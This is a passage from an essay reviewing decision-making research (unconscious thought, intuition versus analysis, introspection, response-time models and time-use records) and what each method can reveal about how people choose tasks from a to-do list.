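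Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested 399 people under the conditions recommended by supporters of the idea that distraction improves complex choices. Participants saw 12 facts about each of four cars or flats, one at a time. The best option had nine good features and the worst had three. Each person made one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent after the puzzles, a difference that chance could easily explain. In six earlier experiments by supporters, the figures were 31 and 62 per cent.

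The team also combined 61 published comparisons. Of these, 12 showed a significant advantage for distraction, 4 showed one for deliberation, and the other 45 showed neither. The studies that favoured distraction tended to be small. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 standard deviations, but this fell to 0.02 after a correction for studies that had probably gone unpublished. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) found no significant benefit for medical decisions either.

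The question isn't completely settled. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) found the effect in two of three experiments with 822 participants in total. In one experiment in *Not Merely Experiential*, people who had been distracted were better at judging possible roommates but didn't make a better final choice, which is what matters for a task list.

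Even a reliable effect would have little bearing on standing out, because a user who scans a list already knows the tasks and doesn't spend three minutes on a puzzle before each decision. More relevantly, Nieuwenstein and colleagues found that people who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average and chose about as well as people who had to think for three minutes. That supports deciding quickly, with or without a question.

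Other experiments compared intuition with analysis directly, and the better approach depended on the task. In *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*, people judged either multiplications or faces, and the researchers counted circular judgments, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

| What people judged | Circles when analysing | Circles when using intuition |
|---|---|---|
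| Multiplications | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Faces | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The groups were small, and on a two-sided test the result for faces has a *p*-value of about 0.07. *Time Is Money* found a similar advantage for analysis in financial choices. People who thought carefully averaged 0.81 and people who relied on intuition averaged 0.71, on a scale where higher scores meant choosing the option with the higher expected value more often. To-do lists contain both kinds of choice. Intuition may be enough to decide between a walk and a game, but deciding which bill to pay first takes some arithmetic.

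People can also describe their unspoken judgements fairly accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the team compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation between the two sets of weights, calculated for each person, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants were also more accurate about how they had chosen than observers who had seen all their choices.

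The same method could show what makes a task stand out. A user would rate each task for pleasure, urgency and importance, then scan the list on some days with a question and on others without one. If urgency explained the choices made without a question much better than pleasure did, the user would know that "standing out" mostly meant "urgent". Nobody appears to have tried this, so it is unclear whether people choosing without a question apply a broader criterion or just a different one.

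### Choices that people have to carry out

Another way to avoid the question is to look at people's revealed preferences instead of what they say. The students in the poster experiment took home the poster they chose, and participants in the film study by Morris and colleagues had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. The equivalent for a to-do list is to record which task the user starts after the scan.

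Such a choice measures which option someone picks at that moment, given the alternatives and what they know. Mood, tiredness, habit and practical obstacles can all affect it. For example, a student may start the laundry because the library is closed. The procedure can affect the choice even when people have to accept the result, since giving reasons changed which poster people took home. A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. Forster gives the example of writing up the minutes of a meeting. He would probably pick this task both when asked what he is resisting doing, because it is dull, and when asked what he is resisting not doing, because leaving it undone would bother him all day.

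Forster's homework shows why these choices can't reveal endorsement. Every evening he chose his toys or the radio over his homework, and every time he spent a freezing morning at his desk. An observer could conclude that he preferred this arrangement, since a boy who was happy with it would have behaved the same way. But Forster thought it was a mess and entirely his own fault.

### Response times

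A slow choice often means that the options are close. Psychologists commonly explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a chooser gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit in favour of one option. Let *v* be the strength of the preference and *a* the amount of evidence that the chooser requires. With the noise set to 1 and no initial bias, the model gives:

- share of choices that go to the preferred option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))
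- average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*), or *a*² when *v* is 0

The times in the table are in seconds, with values of *v* and *a* invented for illustration.

| Chooser | *v* | *a* | Picks the preferred task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, no preference | 0 | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Hasty, clear preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hasty, strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Careful, clear preference | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |

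For the hasty chooser, a stronger preference means a faster answer. Response times could help someone test a question, because two wordings might lead to the same picks while one makes the user hesitate much more. But the careful chooser with a clear preference takes longer than the hasty one with no preference. Times are therefore easier to interpret within one person than between people, but only if that person is equally careful throughout, and a new question could itself make people more careful.

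Reading speed, interruptions, the length of a task's description and habit also affect response times. *Inertia and Decision Making* found that people responded more slowly, and made more errors, when the evidence conflicted with their tendency to repeat the previous choice. Someone who has just said no to ten challengers might similarly hesitate before saying yes to the eleventh, even if they clearly prefer it.

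Response times can't separate desire from endorsement either. A student who starts a game at once may think he has earned a rest, or may know that he should be writing. If he hesitates, he may be torn between what he wants and what he thinks he should do, or he may like two games equally.

### Records of time spent

The crossed-out entries on a paper list are already a rough record of what the user worked on. Forster wrote a 78,000-word book by repeatedly re-entering "Write Book", so his lists would show how many times he worked on it. An app could also record how many minutes he spent each time. Unlike a single choice, such records show what people keep doing after they first choose a task.

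Time-use records measure how a person divided their time, which depends on much more than their priorities. Brushing one's teeth takes a few minutes a day, but most people would rather skip an hour of television than stop doing it. An employer can fill eight hours with work that the employee would never choose. A difficult task takes longer than an easy one of equal importance, and a slow worker spends longer on it than a fast one. Some records also measure something other than time spent on the activity. The DVD customers described earlier held on longest to the films they thought they should watch, apparently because they kept putting off watching them.

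Comparing similar tasks over many weeks would reduce some of these problems, but it still wouldn't show what the person endorses. A reader of Forster admitted to happily spending whole days analysing and rearranging task systems without doing any of the tasks. Ranking activities by logged time would put the rearranging first, even though the reader already knew "what needs to be done" and called the rearranging a way of avoiding it.
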